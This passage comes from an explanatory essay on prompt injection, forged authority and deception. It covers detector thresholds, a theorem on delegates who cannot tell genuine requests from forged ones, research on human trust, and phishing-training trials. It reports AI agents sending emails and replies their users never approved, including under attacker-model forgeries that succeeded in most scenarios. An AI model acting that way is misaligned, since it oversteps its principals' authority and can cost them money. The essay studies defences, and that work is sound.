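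In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained three kinds of prompt-injection detector and tried every threshold from 0 to 1 to see whether any would make up for limited sensitivity. They also tested the detectors on harmless prompts about security and similar subjects, taken from public collections. No threshold let any detector combine high accuracy on attacks with a false-alarm rate of 10% or less on these prompts. At best, the detectors wrongly blocked 23% to 28% of them. The prompts were chosen to be difficult, so a detector would block a much smaller share of ordinary messages.

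The experiments by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian include a case of each kind of change. Their paired emails came with user requests for either a summary only or a reply. Llama 3.3 replied over 97% of the time when the user wanted a reply, and about half the time when the user did not. The researchers then tested a version of Llama with the defensive training from *Meta-SecAlign*, which is meant to make models resist prompt injection. This version replied to nearly all the emails when the user wanted a reply, but also to between 85% and 88% of them when the user did not. The training had mostly shifted the threshold in the wrong direction. The researchers suggest that it taught the model to recognise the form of typical injections, which these emails did not have.

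The same training also made the model worse at flagging suspicious content. On 4,300 injections written by people for a public contest, neither version sent any of the emails the attackers wanted. But when asked to flag suspicious content, the ordinary Llama flagged 89.8% of the injections and the specially trained one only 54.6%.

A record of earlier dealings, by contrast, made agents more sensitive to the difference between permitted and excessive requests. The researchers wrote 300 scenarios in email, programming, project management and finance, in which a user let a colleague ask the agent for certain things. The colleague made one to ten permitted requests, then one that went too far. As the previous section reported, Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out far fewer of the excessive requests when it had seen the permitted ones first. The three models tested carried out 92% to 95% of permitted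 requests without the history and 93% to 94% with it, so the drop did not come from a general reluctance to act.

Meta's two filters, which scored close to chance on the paired emails, received only the email, while the right response depended on what the user had asked for. A filter trained to spot claims of authority would probably do well on this dataset, but it would also block every employee whose approval was real.

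People have trouble with sensitivity too. In *Quantifying Phishing Susceptibility for Detection and Behavior Decisions* (Canfield et al., 2016), participants judged emails and decided what to do with them. They behaved cautiously, but their limited ability to recognise phishing still left them vulnerable. *Setting Priorities in Behavioral Interventions* (Canfield and Fischhoff, 2018) used estimates from earlier research to simulate the costs and benefits of different remedies. Making people more cautious brought a greater net benefit than making them better at telling phishing from genuine emails. This fits the payment example, where a missed forgery costs 500 times as much as a false alarm, but it would not hold for a job in which turning away genuine requests was expensive.

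### Rare attacks

Suppose the $20 check also stopped one genuine request in ten. It would stop 9 forgeries and 99 genuine requests, so eleven of every twelve alarms would be false. The total cost would rise only from $70,000 to $79,900, still less than the cost of refusing everything, but the assistant might well conclude from the false alarms that the check was useless.

The false alarms outnumber the real ones because genuine requests are so much more common. The general formula for precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is

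precision = *fh* / (*fh* + (1 − *f*)*a*)

where *f* is the share of requests that are forged, *h* the share of forgeries the check stops and *a* the share of genuine requests it stops. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this reasoning to systems that look for break-ins on computer networks and concluded that false alarms are what limits their performance.

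Detectors of hijacked AI agents have the same problem, and the usual tests hide it. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations and found that attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases. They then tested their own detector, which scored 0.879, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If 2% of sessions contained attacks, it would raise 12.2 false alerts for every true one, because it was about four times as likely to flag a hijacked session as a harmless one, but harmless sessions would outnumber hijacked ones 49 to 1. These figures assume that the attacker doesn't try to evade the detector.

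People are also worse at catching attacks when attacks are rare. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) gave participants 300 emails to handle in a simulated clerical job, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate, which is also the share of forgeries in the payment example. The researchers point out that the more attacks a company's email filter removes, the worse its staff become at catching the rest.

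The formula for precision applies to every delegate and detector, but the lapse of attention was measured in people. A program with a fixed threshold stops the same share of forgeries whether they make up one message in five or one in a hundred. An AI agent might have a weakness similar to the human one, because what it has just read can affect how it judges the next message, but this would have to be tested.

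### Deciding what is appropriate

The theorem assumes that some standard already determines which actions are appropriate. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian take theirs from contextual integrity, the theory of privacy mentioned in the first section. In this theory, privacy means that personal information flows in ways that suit the social context, such as healthcare, education or family life, not that it stays secret. Nissenbaum (2004) used the theory in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* to argue that surveillance can violate people's privacy even in public places.

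Each context has norms about information. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, uses the example of tenants, who give a building's owner details of their finances without losing any privacy. But people are rightly angry when a close friend tells others about their marriage troubles. The last of the five factors listed in the first section is the transmission principle, Nissenbaum's term for the condition under which information may pass. For instance, a doctor who receives a patient's records in confidence may not sell them to an advertiser. Nissenbaum judges a new practice that breaks an established norm by considering whose interests it affects, which ethical and political values are at stake, and whether it serves the purposes of the context.

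Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend this from sharing information to any action. In the refund case, the employee is the sender, whoever gets the money is the recipient, the company is the party concerned, and a payment replaces the type of information. The transmission principle is that the department head must approve. The employee who lies about the approval falsifies only the transmission principle.

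On this account, an agent may get one of the five facts wrong, or it may get them all right and still misjudge whether the action is legitimate. The theory also explains why a single message can be hard to handle. The message may contain two requests governed by different norms, and permission for one does not extend to the other.

Language-model researchers had used contextual integrity before, not always carefully. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, reviewed nine earlier works and found that most reduced the theory to preventing leaks of sensitive data. Many also used "context" to mean the task at hand, whereas Nissenbaum meant an area of social life with its own roles and purposes. The review predates the theorem, but its second criticism partly applies to the theorem's accompanying experiments, where the norm is usually whatever one user has authorised. The criticism doesn't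 affect the theorem itself, because the theorem works with any standard that labels actions as appropriate or inappropriate.

### An attacker who can revise

The theorem does not establish how hard it is to produce a convincing forgery. To measure this, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian used 150 of their scenarios in which the user had asked only for something like a summary. An attack succeeded if it got the assistant, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, to send an email anyway. The original emails, each with a single false claim of authority, succeeded in one of the 150 scenarios (0.67%).

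The researchers then had a second copy of the same model write the emails. This attacker was given the assistant's standing instructions. After each failure, a third model acted as judge and explained what had gone wrong, and the attacker tried again. It had three separate runs at each scenario, with up to 15 emails per run, and succeeded in 96.7% of the scenarios.

Revision accounts for only part of the increase, since the attacker's first email worked in 61.4% of cases. The main difference was that the attacker usually forged the user's own words, as the previous section described. In the original emails, the sender claimed that the user had agreed to something, and Claude recognised this as a claim by an outsider.

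The setup also made the assistant easier to deceive. Its instructions told it to send email directly when appropriate, without drafting it or asking the user first. It had no tool except sending email, so it could not search the user's sent mail for the message it was supposedly reading. An office assistant could normally ask the user and search the sent mail. The 96.7% is therefore the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded against a delegate with almost no way to verify a message, when the attacker had up to 45 attempts and expert advice after each one.

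The emails that had fooled Claude also worked unchanged on other models, succeeding 63.3% of the time against GPT-5.4, 89.3% against GPT-5.2 and 92.6% against Gemini 3 Pro. Attacks made of meaningless strings of characters often fail on other models because they exploit quirks of the model they were built for. The forged messages worked on all four models because none of them could check whether the user had written them.

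GPT-5.4 still resisted more than a third of these emails. It may have noticed something odd in them, or it may just send fewer emails when in doubt. The test can't distinguish these explanations because it measured only the first of the theorem's two errors. The researchers would also have had to include cases in which the quoted message was real and count how many of those GPT-5.4 refused.

### Whether people face the same limit

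Other proofs that prompt injection cannot be prevented depend on how AI systems work. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) relies on the fact that language models convert instructions and data into points in the same mathematical space. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves that a defence that rewrites prompts before they reach the model cannot make every output safe if it rewrites similar prompts in similar ways and leaves safe ones unchanged. Neither proof applies to a human clerk, and engineers might avoid either limit by building a different kind of system.

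The theorem of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian has no such exception. It applies to a clerk, an AI agent or a committee of experts, as long as the observation is the same in both states. But two delegates who receive the same email rarely have the same observation. A clerk may know the department head's habits, or have heard at lunch that the employee never went on the trip. An AI agent may have access to every refund the company has paid. So each will face some pairs of genuine and forged requests that it can't tell apart but the other can.

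The cost of checking also matters. Most of the $20 in the payment example would pay for a clerk's time. If an AI agent could make an equally good check for 20 cents, checking all 1,000 requests would cost $200, and the total would fall from $70,000 to $50,200. The check would then be worth making even if only one request in 225,000 were forged. The agent would be no better than the clerk at judging an email, but it could verify far more of them for the same money. This assumes that the answer is in a record the agent can search. If the check requires talking to someone who knows the supplier, the clerk may have the advantage.

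Memory also matters when an attacker can keep trying. Suppose a delegate has a 10% chance of accepting a certain forgery and treats each attempt as new. A thief who sends the forgery ten times has a 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%, chance of succeeding at least once. A clerk would remember the earlier attempts, so they would become part of the observation. An AI agent that starts each session with no memory of the last would not remember them, although its developer could give it a log of past requests. The clerk and the agent can differ in this way even if they are equally susceptible to a single message.

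### Manipulation or missing information

The proof doesn't depend on the attacker's intentions. If the employee mistakenly believes that the head approved the refund, the assistant makes the same observation and the two probabilities still add up to 1. Attackers come up only in the definition of a forgery, which is a state that someone could have produced by deception. So the theorem is about missing information, and manipulation is one way that missing information can matter.

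Manipulation is an especially bad source of error, though. Honest mistakes happen at random and often leave signs, such as an employee naming the wrong trip. A manipulator looks for what the assistant cannot check and copies the genuine message as closely as possible. Manipulators can therefore send a forgery every week to exploit a gap in verification that would cause only one honest error a year.

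Much manipulation also works on delegates who have all the information they need. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested this by forbidding their attacking model to invent any permission from the user. It could only argue, for example, that silence would harm the user or that everyone else had already replied. This time the assistant's instructions told it to check with the user when it was unsure. The attack still succeeded against GPT-5.2 79.0% of the time. That figure is rough, because the attacker sometimes broke the rule and claimed that the user had agreed. But in at least one case the assistant confirmed that the user would speak at a conference, even though the user had asked only for a summary and the email contained no false claim of permission. The theorem does not make that kind of failure unavoidable. The same kind of attack rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

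Agents can overstep even when no one is trying to manipulate them. In another experiment, the researchers wrote 100 scenarios in which a colleague forwarded an outsider's email and asked the assistant to do a routine task that the user had authorised, such as updating a record, and to send the outsider a reply that the user had not approved, such as one accepting the terms of a contract. GPT-5.2 sent the unapproved reply in 65 of the 100 scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6.

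The researchers then added a sentence in which the user said that any outside communication needed their approval. GPT-5.4 and Claude stopped sending the replies, and GPT-5.2 sent them in only 12% of scenarios. Here the missing information was about the user's own wishes, and the user could supply it in one sentence. A strict boundary might also block replies that the user would have been happy to send, but the experiment could not detect this, because it measured usefulness by whether the assistant completed the internal task. GPT-5.2's replies in the remaining 12% were a different kind of mistake, since the user had explicitly told it not to send them without approval.

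## Trust, gullibility and vigilance in people

An assistant who believed nothing without proof would be very hard to fool, but would learn almost nothing from colleagues, customers or suppliers. Most people accept most of what they hear, and con artists exploit this. Psychologists disagree about how open people are to deception, and about how far that openness is a defect or an unavoidable part of learning from others. If it is unavoidable, an AI agent that learns from strangers will also be open to some deception.

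### Assuming that people are honest

Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, thinks the benefits of trusting others outweigh the harm of sometimes being deceived. His truth-default theory holds that people are usually honest unless they have a reason not to be, and that listeners believe them unless something prompts doubt. In *When to believe lies*, Levine asks readers to imagine a world without this default. Everyone would have to assess each piece of information before using it, even an inbox assistant reading the time of a meeting, and uncertainty would slow everything down.

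In most conversations, the possibility of a lie never occurs to listeners who believe by default, so they believe the speaker without first deciding whether to trust them. Psychologists rely on this when they have a research assistant pose as another participant in an experiment. Levine (2021) points out in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* that real participants almost never suspect the impostor, so they detect this lie close to 0% of the time.

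People need a trigger, such as a contradiction or a motive to lie, before they doubt a message. As *The Brunswik Lens Model* explains the theory, a strong enough trigger makes the listener scrutinise the message, but a listener who doesn't find enough evidence of deception goes back to believing it. An assistant who notices an unfamiliar address may therefore read the rest of the email closely, find nothing else wrong and pay. In an experiment on statements about sexual harassment, *How Information on a Motive to Lie Influences CBCA-Based Ratings* found that a hint of a motive to lie made people less likely to believe a statement, except when the statement was high quality. A suspicious assistant might likewise still believe a well-made forgery.

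### How well people spot lies

People are bad at spotting lies, even when they know they may be hearing some. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 studies in which 24,483 people tried to tell whether strangers were lying, without training or special aids. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies.

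Overall accuracy depends on how common lies are. Levine and Hee Sun Park model it as the average of accuracy on truths and accuracy on lies, weighted by how common each is. In the previous section's example, 10 of 1,000 payment requests were forged. Someone with the average accuracy from these experiments would judge about 61% of the requests correctly, while someone who believed all of them would judge 99% correctly.

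Believing every request would still cost the company $500,000. The average participant would refuse about 5 of the forgeries and 386 genuine requests, for a total cost of about $304,000, slightly worse than tossing a coin. These figures are only illustrative, because the participants were judging brief encounters with strangers, not emails about payments. But Levine himself says that trust is beneficial where most people are honest and being fooled does little harm. Most people who send requests to an assistant with access to the company's account are honest, but being fooled could empty the account.

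People do poorly in these experiments because a speaker's manner reveals so little. Observers tend to misjudge smooth liars and awkward honest people, and police officers and judges do no better than students. Outside the laboratory, people discover most lies afterwards, through evidence or a confession. They do much better when they know the situation and can check facts, so the assistant should look up the order rather than listen for a nervous voice. In experiments, hearing a speaker being questioned made people more likely to believe the answers but no better at judging them, although well-chosen questions did improve accuracy.

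Suspicion alone doesn't help much either. According to Levine, suspicious people catch more lies but also doubt more truths, so the gains and losses roughly cancel out. In signal detection terms, suspicion moves the threshold for judging something a lie without improving sensitivity. In *Response*, Stel and van Dijk (2021) defend experiments in which distrust made people worse at judging both lies and truths. Levine doubts those results because they conflict with hundreds of others.

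### Epistemic vigilance

In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue that people have a set of mental abilities, which they call epistemic vigilance, for guarding against misinformation. They reject the idea that people believe by default. They reason that speakers want to affect their listeners, and a lie sometimes does that better than the truth. Without protection against such lies, communication would stop being worthwhile for listeners.

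Vigilance is compatible with trust. People walking down a crowded street trust one another not to collide, but they also watch where others are going, mostly without noticing. They pay more attention when someone looks distracted or aggressive. Sperber and colleagues think people listen in much the same way, and ask how someone who believed by default would know when to doubt without already being vigilant.

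The disagreement is partly about an experiment by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues. Participants read statements about supposed Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal indicating whether it was true or false. When the researchers distracted them during the signal, participants tended to remember false statements as true. Gilbert concluded that people first accept what they read and then reject it if they have attention to spare. Sperber and colleagues reply that the participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. When other researchers used statements whose falsehood would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", automatic acceptance disappeared.

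Vigilance also appears early in life. At 16 months, children notice when someone uses a familiar word wrongly, and by two they often try to correct statements they think are false. Three-year-olds prefer informants who have been accurate before and who seem kind. By four, children can predict that a dishonest person will say something false.

If this account is right, people will be more careful with a payment request than with a newsletter, because vigilance takes effort and they make that effort when it matters to them whether a message is true. That could be a problem for delegates. The assistant would be losing the company's money, so the assistant may have less reason to be careful than the manager would.

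The two theories differ less over an email that contains nothing odd. The assistant believes it on both accounts, on Levine's because nothing triggers doubt and on Sperber's because the assistant's vigilance finds no reason for doubt. Sperber and colleagues accept that nobody has a failsafe way to tell true messages from false ones. The theories differ more on why most messages are honest. Sperber (2013), in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, argues that honesty largely results from listeners' vigilance. If suppliers knew that the assistant never compared invoices with orders, they might start padding the invoices. So when an assistant trusts suppliers because they have always been honest, the suppliers may have been honest partly because the assistant's colleagues checked.

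### Whether people trust too much

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, goes further and argues that people are too hard to influence. He makes this case in his book *Not Born Yesterday*, the subject of Freethink's *Hugo Mercier says we’ve been misinformed about misinformation*. Election leaflets and automated calls barely change votes, for example, and Nazi propaganda failed even to make Germans like the Nazis.

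Mercier also explains why emails from supposed Nigerian princes are so absurd, in a passage that asator reposted in *Warum so viele Betrüger behaupten, dass sie nigerianische Prinzen sind*. A scammer has to spend time on everyone who answers, and most people who answered a plausible email would look it up or ask for advice before paying. A preposterous email puts those people off at the start, so the scammer can concentrate on the few who are likely to pay. If most people were gullible, scammers could send plausible emails and catch many more people.

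This evidence is about persuading the public, as in election campaigns, which have to change many votes to succeed. A thief who writes to companies may get rich by fooling one accounts clerk in a thousand. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* adds that people can respond sensibly to small social cues and still be open to manipulation. Mercier doesn't claim that anyone is immune. He told Upworthy Science in *In The Fake News Era, Are We Too Gullible* that people can be tricked, but they resist manipulation much better than they think.

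Experiments with money also suggest that people trust too little. *Trust as a personal resource*, by Fetchenhauer, Dunning and colleagues, describes a game in which one player can keep $10 or send it to an anonymous stranger. If the player sends it, the stranger receives $40 and can return half or keep everything. About 75% of strangers return half, but players typically expect 20% to 30% fewer to do so. Senior managers at an international bank underestimated the strangers' honesty in all 51 seminars where the researchers ran the game.

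The likely reason is that players find out when they have trusted a cheat, but usually not when they have refused to trust an honest stranger. In one version, players watched videos of 56 people and decided whether to trust each one. Only the players who learned how every person had behaved, including those they had turned down, corrected their pessimism. The inbox assistant gets similar feedback. If the assistant pays a forged invoice, everyone in the office hears about it, but if it ignores a good job applicant's email, the applicant applies somewhere else and the office usually doesn't learn of the mistake.

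### Gullible or merely deceived

Gullibility is trust that does not respond to warning signs. On this definition, someone can trust nearly everyone without being gullible, as long as they stop when something seems wrong. *I should have known better* (Teunisse, Case and colleagues, 2020) tested a 12-item questionnaire on scam victims and members of a sceptics' society, and found that gullibility was distinct from trust. The questionnaire measures how easily people are persuaded and how insensitive they are to signs of untrustworthiness. People who scored higher also said they were more likely to answer unsolicited emails. However, the answers are self-reported, and a scam victim may feel more gullible after the scam than before it.

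In experiments reported in *Trust, Gullibility, and Social Intelligence*, Yamagishi, Kikuchi and Kosugi (1999) found that trusting people were more sensitive to signs of untrustworthiness and better at predicting whether others would cooperate. The psychologist Toshio Yamagishi's explanation was that distrustful people avoid risky dealings and so get little practice at judging others. Many people nonetheless think trust is naive. When Yamagishi asked Japanese students about two proverbs, one advising people to regard everyone as a thief and the other promising that they will never meet a devil, 66% thought that believers in the first were smarter (Yamagishi 2011, *Trust and Social Intelligence*).

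Later research casts doubt on this. *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments* describes a large replication effort that found no relationship between how trusting people generally are and how accurately they detect lies. More trusting people believed more of what they heard, whether it was true or false. A company therefore can't expect either a trusting or a distrustful clerk to be especially good at spotting fraud.

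Mercier himself once gave money to a con man. A well-dressed stranger said he was a doctor with an urgent appointment and no wallet, and asked for 20 euros for a taxi. He offered a business card with a number to call for repayment, but nobody answered when Mercier rang it. According to Big Think, Mercier says that once he had accepted the man was a doctor, it made sense to trust him with the money. There were some warning signs, since the man was a stranger asking for cash and he had supplied the only means of checking his story.

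A delegate can also be deceived without missing any warning sign. Suppose a thief takes over a supplier's email account, reads its old messages and writes to the assistant in the supplier's usual style with new bank details. The amount is right and the invoice is due. The email contains no warning signs, so even an assistant who responds to every warning sign will pay unless they verify the new details by phoning the supplier. The theorem in the previous section describes this situation. If the same email had come from a misspelled address and the assistant had noticed but paid anyway, that would have been gullible, and better judgement could have prevented it.

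Intelligence does not reliably protect against either mistake. In Scientific American's *In the Con We Trust*, the writer Maria Konnikova says that people easily recognise a scam when it happens to someone else, but think of it as good fortune they deserve when it happens to them.

### Authority, urgency and gradual commitment

Con artists can also make a delegate less likely to notice warning signs or act on them. In a study for the UK Office of Fair Trading on how scams cause errors of judgement, University of Exeter psychologists found that scammers imitate official institutions and established businesses because people tend to obey authority (described in Schneier 2009, *The Psychology of Being Scammed*). Scammers also appeal to greed, fear or the wish to be liked, which makes people less inclined to think carefully about what they are reading.

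Authority works especially well on delegates because following instructions is part of their job. Authority also makes it awkward to check whether an instruction is genuine. People are generally reluctant to accuse others of lying, according to *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, and Fetchenhauer and colleagues report that people avoid showing distrust because it hurts and angers others. An assistant who phones the finance director to ask whether she sent an email may worry about looking foolish or seeming to accuse her of something.

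Urgency makes it seem riskier to wait for verification. If a deposit has to arrive by noon and the finance director is on a plane until two, an assistant may think that waiting for her answer means losing the deal. A thief can add that the deal is confidential, which discourages the assistant from asking anyone else. But genuine deals also have deadlines, and directors are sometimes unreachable, so an assistant who ignored every urgent request would not keep the job for long.

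Gradual commitment is a slower method, in which each request goes only a little further than the one before. A thief might begin by asking an assistant who handles invoices, then send a harmless correction to an address, and only weeks later ask for a payment to a new account. By then the thief seems like a familiar contact. The assistant may also find it hard to refuse, because that would mean admitting that agreeing to the earlier requests was a mistake. Schneier on Security gives the example of the "big store" cons of the Depression, in which teams of swindlers set up fake businesses to draw in victims. In the modern fraud known as pig butchering, scammers spend a long time building trust online before they take the victim's money.

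### The strip-search calls

Starting in 1994, a man claiming to be a police officer phoned restaurants and grocery stores across the United States and persuaded managers to strip-search their employees. In at least two cases, the person searched was a customer. Over a decade or more, people in 30 states reported more than 70 such calls, most of them to fast-food restaurants in small towns.

A manager who runs a restaurant for its owner is a delegate, and the caller was an outsider with no authority over the business. But an owner would usually want the manager to cooperate with the police, so a rule to obey only the owner would have been too strict. The caller had to convince the manager of one false thing, that he was a police officer. During the call, the manager was talking to him and not to someone who might have said that the police don't work this way.

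The calls were also long, which gave the caller time to work up to a strip search that few managers would have agreed to in the first minute. Unlike the email from the supplier's real account, the calls contained obvious warning signs, and a manager could have hung up and phoned the local police station. By the definition above, the managers who complied were gullible, at least during the call. Nobody knows what share of managers complied, because those who hung up had little reason to report the call.

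### Human defences and language models

Schneier on Security attributes fast-food workers' refusal to empty the cash drawer to several layers of defence. The first is instinct, which gives people a rough sense of what is normal and makes them especially careful about things they can't undo. The second is social norms. People remember who has helped or cheated them, and feelings such as gratitude and anger lead them to respond in kind. The third is workplace procedures, such as approvals and rules about when to call a supervisor. People also have what the essay calls an interruption reflex, the impulse to stop and think again when something feels wrong.

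These defences can conflict. According to the essay, workers often follow the rules when a customer gets angry, but may break them when a superior gives the order. Something like this probably happened in the strip-search calls, where managers' respect for a supposed police officer outweighed their sense of what was proper. A firm company policy against searches might have helped, because managers could have cited it without having to decide whether the caller was lying.

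The essay, online by March 2026, calls the language models of the time "far more gullible than people". According to the essay, they fall for flattery, false urgency and appeals to what everyone else is doing, tricks that would not fool a child of eight or nine. A worker who was unsure about emptying the cash drawer would ask the boss, while a model tends to make the decision itself. As an example of poor judgement, the essay gives a Taco Bell ordering system that crashed when a customer asked for 18,000 cups of water, a request that a human worker would have laughed at.

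Examples like these can't show how much more gullible models are, because they don't compare people and models on the same task. A later section covers experiments that do. The claim also predates OpenAI's July 2026 results for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it may be less true now. The essay attributes models' overconfidence and eagerness to please to training, and the missing interruption reflex to engineering. Developers could change both. OpenAI's updated browser agent already showed something like that reflex when it asked its user about the resignation email.

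Schneier and Raghavan are less hopeful about security in general. They suspect that an AI agent can be only two of fast, smart and secure. For a drive-through they would choose fast and secure, with a model trained narrowly to take food orders and pass everything else to a manager. That would protect the cash drawer, but the inbox assistant's job is largely to handle the requests that such a model would send to the manager.

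## Phishing experiments at work and the effect of training

Many employers, or firms they hire, test staff by sending fake phishing emails to their work inboxes and recording who clicks on the link. Anyone who clicks usually lands on a page that explains the trick, a method called embedded training. Because the staff are busy with their real jobs and don't know which email is the test, their position is much closer to the inbox assistant's than that of volunteers who watch strangers and guess who is lying. The exercises also show how far people can learn to resist manipulation, which bears on whether the weakness is irreducible.

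### Ten lures at a medical centre

In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed eight months of simulated phishing in 2023 at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre in California. The 19,789 employees included doctors, nurses, accountants and administrators, and each received about one phishing email a month from a set of ten. The medical centre randomly assigned them to five groups of roughly 3,950 people. In four groups, anyone who clicked saw either a page of advice or an interactive exercise with questions, and this training was either general or about the email that had just fooled them. In the control group, anyone who clicked saw only an error page that didn't mention phishing.

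| Lure | Share of recipients who clicked |
|---|---|
| Outlook password reset | 1.8% |
| Problem with a login account | 1.9% |
| Enrolment for benefits | 7.6% |
| Shared Microsoft document | 9.0% |
| Medical document on OneDrive | 9.2% |
| DocuSign document | 9.6% |
| Building evacuation | 10.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 18.6% |
| Dress code | 27.7% |
| Vacation policy | 30.8% |

Training lowered the click rate by an average of 1.7 percentage points, a statistically significant but small effect. Click rates for the weakest and strongest lures differed by 29 points, about 17 times as much. The vacation email fooled 31.0% of the control group and between 29.9% and 32.0% of each trained group, so training made essentially no difference to it.

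An attacker who writes to many people may need only one of them to click. If 100 people each have a 10% chance of clicking, and they decide independently, the probability that at least one clicks is more than 99.9%. Lowering each person's chance to 8.3% leaves that probability above 99.9%. With the password reset, the least effective of the ten lures, at least one of the 100 would still click about 84% of the time.

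Most of these clicks were avoidable, unlike the errors that the theorem describes. The lures contained warning signs that a careful reader could have used to tell them from genuine emails, and the tailored training pages highlighted these signs in the email that the employee had just clicked on. Employees who clicked either didn't look for the signs or didn't recognise them.

Employees at the medical centre also had to take a yearly security course, which they took at different times. If the course worked but its effect faded, people who had just finished it should have clicked less than people who had taken it eleven months before. Ho and colleagues found no significant link between clicking and time since the course. The odds of clicking (the chance of clicking divided by the chance of not clicking) were 0.2% lower for each additional 30 days, a tiny difference in the opposite direction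 from a fading benefit. But because everyone had to take the course, this comparison can't rule out a lasting benefit that all of them shared.

### Training that few people read

Staff completed only 24% of the embedded training sessions, and more than half of all sessions ended within ten seconds. Depending on the type of training, between 37% and 51% of sessions lasted zero seconds, although software that blocks the timing script may account for some of those. Boredom with repeated training doesn't seem to explain the low completion rate, because staff completed 23% of their first sessions and 24% of later ones.

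Embedded training also misses most of the staff, because only people who click receive it, and in a typical exercise only about 10% of employees clicked. Many of the others needed the training too, since hundreds of people who had avoided seven lures clicked on the eighth.

The most encouraging result is that people who completed an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later lure than people who were offered such exercises but had not completed one. The people who finished may have been more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues doubt that this selection effect is the whole explanation, because people who completed the static page did no better than people who hadn't. But the two kinds of training may select different people. Completing the static page took only a click on a button at the bottom, while completing the exercise meant answering every question, which conscientious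 people are probably more likely to do. To settle the matter, a trial would have to get a random half of the staff to finish the exercise.

Employees who completed several static training pages had 18.5% higher odds of clicking for each additional page. This could also be a selection effect, because only employees who keep clicking see several pages. However, the researchers adjusted for the number of earlier failures.

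### Whether a few people do most of the clicking

Staff clicked on about 12.7% of the 147,901 emails in the San Diego trial, and 56% of them clicked at least once. If everyone had been equally likely to click, and each email had been a fresh chance, the figure would have been higher. The average employee received about 7.5 emails, so the expected share who clicked at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.127)<sup>7.5</sup> ≈ 64%

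If all staff had been equally likely to fall for any given lure, about 65% would have failed at least once, allowing for differences between lures, or a point or two fewer after also accounting for people who joined or left partway through. The actual figure was 56%, which suggests that clicks were concentrated among some people. Repeat failures also suggest this, since 3.5% of staff failed four or more times, compared with about 1% if everyone had been alike.

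Clicks were somewhat concentrated, but the problem was not limited to a few careless employees. About a tenth of the medical centre's staff clicked three or more times, and they accounted for roughly a third of all clicks.

Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, studied repeat clickers using records of 17 simulated phishing campaigns that a research university ran between 2016 and 2020, covering 19,341 staff. People who had clicked on one lure clicked on the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for people who had not. Some people may be more prone to click because of their job or habits, but clicking and then seeing the training page might also change how someone treats the next email.

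After adjusting for stable differences between people, Hydari and colleagues estimated that clicking and then seeing the training page raised the chance of clicking next time by an average of 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. They conclude that most repeat clicking comes from those stable differences. The lower estimates fit that conclusion better, since 7.1 points would be about two-thirds of the gap. The effect nearly disappeared when the page appealed to emotion or explained how to report an email. Everyone who clicked saw a page, so the researchers couldn't separate the effect of the training from that of the click itself.

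### Training that did harm

The San Diego result was mild compared with that of an earlier trial by researchers at the Swiss university ETH Zurich. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Capkun, 2022) describes the 15-month trial at a company of more than 56,000 people in logistics, finance, transport and IT. The company sent eight fake phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees. Half of the employees, chosen at random, saw a training page if they did something dangerous, such as entering a password or enabling a program hidden in an attachment. The other half saw no training.

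The trained group did worse, taking 2,730 dangerous actions, 27% more than the untrained group's 2,155. Its members also clicked more often, and 801 of them clicked on two or more lures, compared with 647 in the untrained group.

A questionnaire after the trial suggests a possible explanation. Among respondents who remembered the training page, 43% agreed that seeing it had made them feel safe, and 40% agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have thought the company had just stopped a real attack. If so, they learned from the page that clicking was harmless because someone else would catch the mistake. Only 151 people completed the questionnaire, so this explanation is tentative.

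Warnings worked much better. A random third of the staff saw a short notice above each fake email saying that it looked suspicious, and another third saw a longer notice that listed the reasons. The remaining third saw no notice and clicked on about 10% of the emails, compared with 3.6% for the short notice and 3.3% for the long one. The difference between the two notices was not significant.

The company put these notices only on the fake emails, though, so the staff had a detector that never made a mistake. A real filter would also flag some genuine invoices and miss some forged ones. After enough false alarms people might stop paying attention, and some employees in the trial may have learned that a notice meant a test. The result shows that people respond to a reliable warning at the moment of decision, but not how well they would respond to an unreliable one.

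### Reminders and lessons

In *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024), the same three researchers and two more colleagues sent three lures over six weeks to 4,554 employees of a large company in Switzerland. This time they tried to separate the effect of the training's content from its effect as a reminder. Some employees who entered their login details on a fake site saw a training page. Others learned by email the next morning that they had failed a test and would have to take a course if they failed another. A control group heard nothing.

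Both measures helped the people who were most easily fooled. In the control group, 10 of the 127 employees who failed at least one test failed all three. The figures were 1 of 151 with the training page and 2 of 136 with the email. Only the email significantly reduced clicks. Lain and colleagues conclude that training works by reminding people that phishing exists, and that its content adds nothing.

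The first half of that conclusion is less well supported than the second. The email threatened a penalty and copied in the employee's manager, so it was much more than a reminder. The researchers acknowledge that they never tested a reminder alone. But an email with no lesson worked at least as well as the lesson, so the lesson can't have contributed much.

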